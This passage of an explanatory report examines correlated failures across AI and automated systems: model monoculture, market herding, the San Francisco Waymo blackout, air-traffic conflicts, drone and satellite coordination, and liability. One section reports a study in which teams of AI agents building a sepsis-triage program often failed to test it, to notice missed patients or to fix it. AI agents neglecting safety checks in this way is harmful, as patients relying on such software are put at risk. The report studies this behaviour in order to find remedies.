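Ballestero and colleagues also gave the models personas based on the age, job and other characteristics of the human participants. The personas made the models' answers more like people's, but the models were still worse at avoiding matches. For pairs of different models, the personas did not reduce unwanted matches, and they made matching harder when it was rewarded. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy changed the matching rate by only about two percentage points.

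Copies of the same model gave matching answers less often when the researchers asked each one to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random. They matched 12% of the time, compared with 26% when the same models were rewarded for differing. The models could therefore have differed more often than they did, and a developer who knows that agents need to spread out can include this procedure in the agents' instructions. Using a random number generator to choose from the list would probably work even better.

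These were single questions with no chance to correct a mistake. Two delivery robots that pick the same doorway can see each other and move, which resolves the conflict unless both move to the same second choice.

### Signs of herding in financial markets

*When AI Fails* (Cao, Wang and Yang, 2026) uses a natural experiment in cryptocurrency markets. Ballestero and colleagues describe it as field evidence that access to generative AI led to a monoculture there. AIDA reports that the number of blockchain addresses trading on price gaps quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. That count doesn't show whether the traders are similar, because easier programming could produce either many similar traders or a greater variety.

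*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, by Xiaoxue He, uses ChatGPT outages to study small investors in ordinary shares. Their opinions about the same share diverged more when ChatGPT was down. A measure of how closely they coordinated across shares in an industry was 0.141 during outages and 0.208 in the comparison periods. This suggests that ChatGPT normally makes investors' views more alike. An outage could also reduce coordination by keeping the investors who react fastest to news out of the market.

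Financial authorities have mostly warned about what could happen. Ross and colleagues cite a December 2025 report on AI by scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's whole financial system, for the concern that institutions with similar models may behave more alike and become harder to supervise. The Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, have all warned that widespread use of the same AI models could make markets move together and amplify stress, according to Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That's Terrifying* (2026). Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, feared that firms could lose any financial incentive to use an alternative model.

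*Herding* in the strict sense means ignoring one's own information and copying others. In laboratory trading games, language models seem to do this less than people do. But agents that never observe each other's trades can still all sell at once if they draw the same conclusion from the same news, so a low tendency to copy is only partly reassuring.

Correlated failure also depends on the type of AI. In a European Central Bank working paper, Kazinnik (2026) studied AI investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. If many investors withdraw at once, the fund may have to sell assets cheaply, which leaves the remaining investors with losses. Q-learning programs, like those in the pricing simulations, coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models interpreted the situation correctly but formed different beliefs, which weakened their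 coordination. A regulator who assumed that all AI investors behave alike would have misjudged both the cause of the problem and the remedy.

### The case for and against diversity

The obvious remedy for a monoculture is to use several programs. Suppose five programs each run 200 of the fleet's 1,000 cars, with p at 0.01. Cars with the same program have a correlation of 0.1, as before.

| Software | Standard deviation of daily failures |
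|---|---|
| One program | 31.6 |
| Five programs, with a correlation of 0.05 between them | 24.6 |
| Five programs, with no correlation between them | 14.4 |

A flaw in one program can directly disable at most 200 cars. But this benefit depends heavily on how different the programs are, and Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that buying from five companies does not guarantee that the programs will differ much.

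Engineers observed correlated failure long before language models. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students at two universities had written separately from the same specification. Across a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent. Some inputs are hard to handle, and different programmers get them wrong for similar reasons.

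Using different programs also doesn't protect against an outside event that affects them all. Five robotaxi companies that depend on the same mobile network can lose contact with their cars at the same time if it fails. The Amazon outage of October 2025 disrupted customers whose own software had little in common. To reduce this risk, companies would have to vary their suppliers too, but a company may not know which suppliers its own suppliers use.

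Even when diversity works, it can cause more ordinary breakdowns, because the other programs may be worse than the best one. If one program fails on 1% of days and the other four on 1.5%, the fleet's average rises from 10 failures a day to 14. In exchange, the city gets a smaller chance of a disastrous day. That could be worthwhile for ambulances, which a city needs most in a disaster, but not for delivery robots.

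Different programs may also behave incompatibly, as the models trained on American and Indian driving rules did when an ambulance came up behind them. If cars run five different programs, there are 15 possible pairings when two cars meet, ten of them between different programs, compared with one if every car runs the same program. Engineers have to check all 15 pairings and recheck five after an update to any one program. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring is easier to trace to its source with a single program than with a mixture.

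No company has much reason to bear these costs alone. Ross and colleagues note that each company wants the most capable model available, even if everybody would be safer with more variety. A regulator could require variety, but it would first have to measure how alike the models are on the decisions that matter, because counting suppliers wouldn't be enough.

Hedden and Raghavan consider a different solution, in which everyone uses one *ensemble*, a program that combines the judgements of many programs. In their analysis, an ensemble can decide at least as well as separate programs, and often better, though it may not be practical to build. It would help most with errors of judgement, but if the combining software crashed, every user would still be left without a decision.

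Agents that share a program can also have different information. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms use AI to screen applicants, half of whom are highly productive. If both AI systems rely on applicants' CVs, 69% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If one uses CVs and the other uses letters, the figure is 73%, although the letters are no more informative than the CVs.

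Programs that need to work together can follow the same published rules and still differ in other ways. Robotaxis should all drive on the same side of the road, but they don't need to recharge at the same hour or install an update on the same night. Choosing these times at random can spread them out without the expense of writing several driving programs.

Staged releases would have limited the CrowdStrike failure. If the company had sent the faulty file to 1% of the affected computers first and waited an hour, about 80,000 machines would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, though these make the last computers wait longest for protection against a new attack. They also catch only flaws that appear quickly. Software that fails only during a power cut can pass every stage and reach every computer before a power cut exposes the flaw.

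## People as a fallback, and who sets the rules

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness of this kind. Waymo's cars could cross junctions with dead traffic lights, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to check first, and that evening too many cars sent requests at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but may ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that the cars had little trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and the assistants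 fell behind. Some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, including some unrelated to dark signals, such as waits in ordinary traffic. In over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. How long the cars blocked the road matters more than the number of stops, but Waymo declined to say at a city hearing in March 2026.

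The city's records are incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than reporting robotaxi incidents. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of those calls on hold, in one case for most of 53 minutes.

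The surge in requests was only part of the problem. A Waymo was already in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm, hours before the assistants fell behind. Reports also peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service, because the suspension stopped new rides but did not move cars that were already stuck.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. Waymo called it a novel challenge. Missy Cummings of George Mason University disagreed, pointing out in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that California loses power all the time.

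### Why the help ran out

Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars request help, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each of which normally requests help once every 100 minutes of driving. The company has 20 assistants, who each handle one request a minute. The cars send about ten requests a minute, so about half the assistants are free at any moment.

In a blackout, each car asks every 10 minutes instead. If all 1,000 cars kept driving, they would send 100 requests a minute, five times what the assistants can clear. But a waiting car sends no new requests. The queue therefore grows until only 200 cars are moving, because 200 cars send 20 requests a minute. The other 800 wait. When the queue is this long, the number of moving cars is

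staff × minutes of driving between requests ÷ minutes to clear a request.

| Driving time between requests | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | about 990 | about 10 | 1 minute |
| 25 minutes | 500 | 500 | 25 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 200 | 800 | 40 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100 | 900 | 45 minutes |

Twenty assistants should be enough on a normal day. If cars request help independently and together average ten requests a minute, they send more than 20 in only about one minute out of 600. In a blackout, the requests are no longer independent, because every car has the same reason to send one.

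A larger fleet can make the problem worse. On a normal day, 10,000 cars would send about 100 requests a minute, and 130 assistants could handle them about as reliably as 20 did for the smaller fleet, because random peaks and lulls partly cancel out. The company could therefore cut its staff from 20 assistants per thousand cars to 13. In the same blackout, only 13% of the larger fleet would keep moving, versus 20% of the smaller one.

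The example also assumes that every answer frees a car. If five robotaxis are stuck nose to tail, only the one in front can move, so answering the other four first frees none of them. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. Smith speculated that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone, and that such a jam is difficult to clear if the company treats each car as independent.

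### What changed afterwards

A company could hire enough assistants for the worst day, but most of them would have nothing to do on other days. Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information, so they need to ask less often. In the example, if this prevented nine out of ten requests, each car would again make one request every 100 minutes, and 20 assistants would be enough. But one decision now applies to every car in the region, so a mistake in it could cause a correlated failure.

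Waymo also set up an alert for spikes in requests about dark signals, and told the March hearing that it had created a system for prioritizing problems. It would not tell the city's supervisors its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, although it has published worldwide figures.

San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo, responding to questions from the California Public Utilities Commission, said the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the Commission's new rules to address. The Commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September, covers topics such as exemptions, permits and airports but has no section on emergency plans. The Commission has kept the wider proceeding open.

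### When a person adds a conflicting instruction

Even a prompt human answer can do harm if it contradicts instructions the machines have already coordinated. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, the controller's order to descend reached the Russian crew about seven seconds before the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) told them to climb, and the controller then repeated the order. The DHL crew reported by radio that they were following a TCAS instruction to descend, but the controller had turned to another aircraft and missed the report.

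German investigators found that the controller was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, which was customary on quiet nights. Technicians were working on the equipment, so part of the collision warning system was off and the main telephone line was down. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens but could not get through by phone. As in San Francisco, managers had staffed for a normal night, and then several things needed attention at once.

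In January 2001, two Japan Airlines planes nearly collided after a controller mixed up their flight numbers and one crew followed the controller instead of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. A violent manoeuvre to avoid the collision injured about 100 people. International rules were still unclear about which instruction took priority when two other planes collided over Überlingen 17 months later.

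The rules on this now cover controllers as well as pilots. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must not try to change that plane's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also improved TCAS so that if one plane goes the wrong way, the unit in the other can reverse its own instruction.

A remote assistant could make a similar mistake with robotaxis. Suppose cars A and B are nose to nose and B's software starts to reverse. A's assistant, looking at video from a few seconds earlier, tells A to reverse too. Both cars back out, and the standoff starts again. An assistant who could see B's planned move would not have told A to reverse.

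On roads, drivers must usually obey a police officer even when the traffic lights conflict with the officer's signals. In the cockpit, the automated system, TCAS, overrides the human controller instead. The difference makes sense because TCAS has newer information than the controller and only seconds to act, while a police officer may know about a crash around the corner that no car can detect.

Robotaxis have had trouble with this rule. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymos had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Waymo then issued a recall, a software update that covers closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic.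 In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. A human driver would judge from the uniform and the situation, and would sometimes be wrong.

### When safety is nobody's job

Even when their instructions don't conflict, people and machines can also fail to deal with a problem because each leaves it to someone else. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In experiments in the 1960s, people were slower to help a stranger when they believed others could hear the emergency too.

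*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in teams of AI agents. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but it was impossible to do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

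The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a manager and eight coders who each wrote one part of the program, all running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability.

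In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, or to try to fix it once they had noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points.

Several remedies raised the teams' average score in the sepsis task:

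| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain after adjusting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| One coder becomes safety lead and may change any part of the program | 26 points | 6 points |
| The manager writes a safety specification for everyone | 15 points | 14 points |
| Both | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead seems to have worked by getting somebody to test and repair the whole program. The specification hardly changed how the coders tested and repaired it, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious in their own parts. A lead alone helped some models more than others, and using both was the most reliable. Neither telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety nor having the coders review each other's work reliably closed the gap.

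The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the news task, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model. The AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had ended, which could exaggerate the link, although it had to quote evidence for each label. All the agents were Anthropic models. The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, but a hospital with a fixed budget might have preferred the cheaper program.

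The safety lead in these teams was an agent, so the role doesn't necessarily require a person. But whoever fills it needs authority over every part of the group, like the lead agents that helped share out a token budget in the study by Paliskara and colleagues. Rival robotaxi companies have no common manager to appoint such a lead, so they would have to agree on rules before their cars meet, as drone and satellite operators have done.

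### How drone operators share flight plans

Delivery drones from different companies can fly over the same suburb without a controller directing each one. The standards organisation ASTM published the main procedure in 2021. It works as follows:

1. Before a flight, the operator's software describes the route as blocks of airspace, each with a start and end time.
2. The software asks a shared directory which other companies have flights planned nearby. The directory holds only enough information to find those companies, and not the full plans.
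3. The software gets the plans from the companies directly and looks for overlaps.
4. If there are none, it registers the new flight. The directory refuses the registration unless the software can prove that it has seen the latest version of every plan nearby.

The last step prevents a race condition like the one in the Amazon outage. If a competitor registers a flight between steps 3 and 4, the software's proof is out of date and the software has to check again. When two plans overlap, a flight with higher priority, such as a medical emergency, can take the space. If the flights have equal priority, the one that registered first normally keeps it.

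In July 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed two delivery companies, Wing and Zipline, to share airspace near Dallas in this way, without ground observers watching the drones. Since January 2023, EU rules have given police and other special flights priority in designated airspace and treated all other flights as first come, first served.

A company could book airspace it may not need, like the assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant. A regulator could discourage this with a fee or a limit on unused bookings. Shared flight plans also protect drones only from other flights whose operators have filed plans, not from obstacles. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same construction crane in Arizona, one after the other.

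### How NASA and SpaceX settled who moves

Satellite operators used to settle close approaches case by case, often by email. In September 2019, the European Space Agency and SpaceX discussed a possible collision between the agency's Aeolus satellite and one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and saw no need to act. The estimated risk then rose. SpaceX's operator missed the later messages because of a fault in the company's paging system, so the agency moved Aeolus.

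If both sides act without talking, they can cancel out each other's efforts. Suppose two satellites will pass 100 metres apart, and each operator raises its satellite's orbit by a kilometre. The satellites will still pass 100 metres apart. NASA and SpaceX ruled this out in an agreement of March 2021:

1. The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns operators of close approaches, usually days ahead. Operators also share their satellites' planned paths, which tend to be more accurate than tracking from the ground.
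2. If the risk is too high, the Starlink satellite moves, either automatically or on an operator's command.
3. NASA's spacecraft stays on its path unless SpaceX says that the Starlink satellite will not move.

Starlink satellites made about 145,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to May 2025, most of them to avoid objects other than NASA's. That is about 800 a day, too many for people to arrange by email. But the agreement between NASA and SpaceX binds only those two organisations. In December 2025, SpaceX said that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and that as far as it knew nobody had coordinated the launch with other operators.

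Both procedures need participants to know who operates the other machine, where it is going and which machine has priority. The table compares these procedures with what is publicly known about rival robotaxis on a narrow street.

| | Delivery drones | NASA and Starlink | Rival robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registered operator and flight | Catalogued satellite with a known operator | Number plate and company markings |
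| Shared data | Planned airspace and times | Predicted orbits and planned manoeuvres | None |
| Priority | Urgent flights, then whoever registered first | Starlink moves | Traffic law, which leaves many standoffs open |
| Usual warning | Before take-off | Days | Seconds |

Robotaxis could copy the identification and data sharing with existing technology, but priority is harder. SpaceX has reasons to give way to NASA, since it has thousands of satellites, each avoidance manoeuvre takes little fuel, and NASA is one of its largest customers. A robotaxi company would be unlikely to agree that its cars should always reverse for a competitor's. A rule that alternates priority, such as one based on number plates and the date, would be easier to accept.

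### Who could write the rules

**Operators** know what their software can do, and two of them can reach an agreement quickly, as NASA and SpaceX did. But three companies that negotiate in pairs need three agreements, and ten need 45. Operators also have little reason to consider people who aren't their customers, such as pedestrians and bus passengers. Competition law should allow rivals to agree on which car reverses, as long as they don't use the meetings to discuss fares or divide up neighbourhoods.

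**Standards bodies** can replace those 45 agreements with one document that newcomers can also follow. They are good at setting message formats and definitions, and definitions can matter a great deal. SAE, the engineers' association that defines the levels of driving automation, expects a level 4 car to reach a safe state without a person's help. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for that state. A car that stops in a lane of traffic to wait for assistance, where a human driver wouldn't, should arguably count as level 3. However, companies can usually ignore such standards, and standards committees are badly placed to decide whose passengers should lose time.

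**Regulators** can bind everybody, including a company that would gain by refusing to sign an agreement. They can also represent people who don't own a robotaxi. But they work slowly and depend on companies for data. The level of government also matters. Smith describes local officials as often among the people in the field who are best informed and have the least power.

Drone traffic combines all of these. Companies and public agencies developed and tested the procedure, ASTM wrote it down, and the FAA decides who may fly. The same division of work seems the most promising for robotaxis. The regulator would require companies to have a common rule for standoffs but would not have to design the messages itself.

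Software agents that trade or shop often meet on a platform whose owner can set the rules, much as stock exchanges operate circuit breakers. The owner can also remove an agent at once, which no standards body can do. However, an owner who earns a fee from each transaction has a reason to tolerate too many transactions. Agents that contact each other directly have no shared platform owner, so they depend on open protocols and general law.

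### The rules in force in late 2026

California has some of the most detailed rules for driverless cars. The DMV adopted a new set in April 2026, after the blackout, and phased in parts of it over the following months. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), they include the following:

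- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes.
- Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company has 72 hours to respond.
- A company needs a permit, and has to submit a *safety case*, a document with evidence that its cars and operations are safe.
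- The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, and can revoke its permit.

The 30-second limit comes from a state law passed in 2024, before the blackout. SFMTA objected that a draft of the DMV's rules relied on companies to certify that they meet the limit, and it asked for regular data on actual response times. The two-minute rule requires a company to tell its cars to leave, but a car stuck behind another robotaxi can't leave.

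California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* also requires a company to describe how it assigns requests to remote assistants and how it decides how many assistants it needs. The section on assistants sets no minimum number and does not mention surges in requests. A company could therefore describe a method that assumes requests arrive independently and still meet this requirement. Regulators could instead ask how many cars would keep moving if every car in a district needed help within the same ten minutes.

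These provisions mostly govern how each company deals with the authorities. None of them decides which of two robotaxis should reverse.

### Liability when no single agent is at fault

Suppose robotaxis from two companies meet on a narrow street and neither gives way. An ambulance gets stuck behind them, and its patient suffers lasting harm. It is easy to show that each car contributed, since either would have driven on if the other had not been there. Fault is harder to prove, because each car stopped safely and followed its own rules, and an engineer who examined either program might find no defect.

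The patient could argue that the companies were careless as organisations, because they knew that such standoffs happen and could have agreed on a tie-breaking rule. The same argument applies to a company that has too few assistants for a foreseeable blackout. A court would then be judging the company's planning rather than the car's last decision, and would need the company's internal records to do so.

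California makes companies prove that they can pay damages, but this doesn't settle who owes them. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company running robotaxis in commercial service can meet this requirement by showing that it can pay for harm "arising from collisions or accidents". A car that stops and delays an ambulance has not collided with anything, and lawyers could argue about whether the delay counts as an accident.

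The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some claims easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them. A court can also presume that a product was defective if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. But the patient's claim still requires a defective product, and two sound programs that work badly together may not count as one.

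Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, by contrast, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. This spares the victim a long dispute between companies, though the Act has the same difficulty with delays that involve no accident.

The law on software agents is clearer about contracts than about liability for harm. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly all US states have adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed it, so someone whose assistant buys the wrong sofa may have to pay for it. The act has no rule for who should compensate a third party when many assistants, each acting within its instructions, together overload a booking system.

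Who pays for the harm also affects whether companies prevent it. Suppose standoffs between two companies' fleets cause £100,000 of harm a year, and a shared rule that would prevent them costs each company £30,000 a year. If victims can't prove fault, the companies pay nothing and have no financial reason to adopt the rule. If each company has to pay half the damages, the rule costs it £30,000 a year but saves it £50,000.

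A compensation fund could pay victims without deciding who was at fault. But if ten companies of equal size shared its costs equally, these standoffs would cost each of the two companies involved only £10,000 a year, so the shared rule would no longer be worth £30,000 to them. The fund would have to charge companies according to how often their cars get stuck, which would require the stop data that Waymo normally asks regulators to keep confidential.
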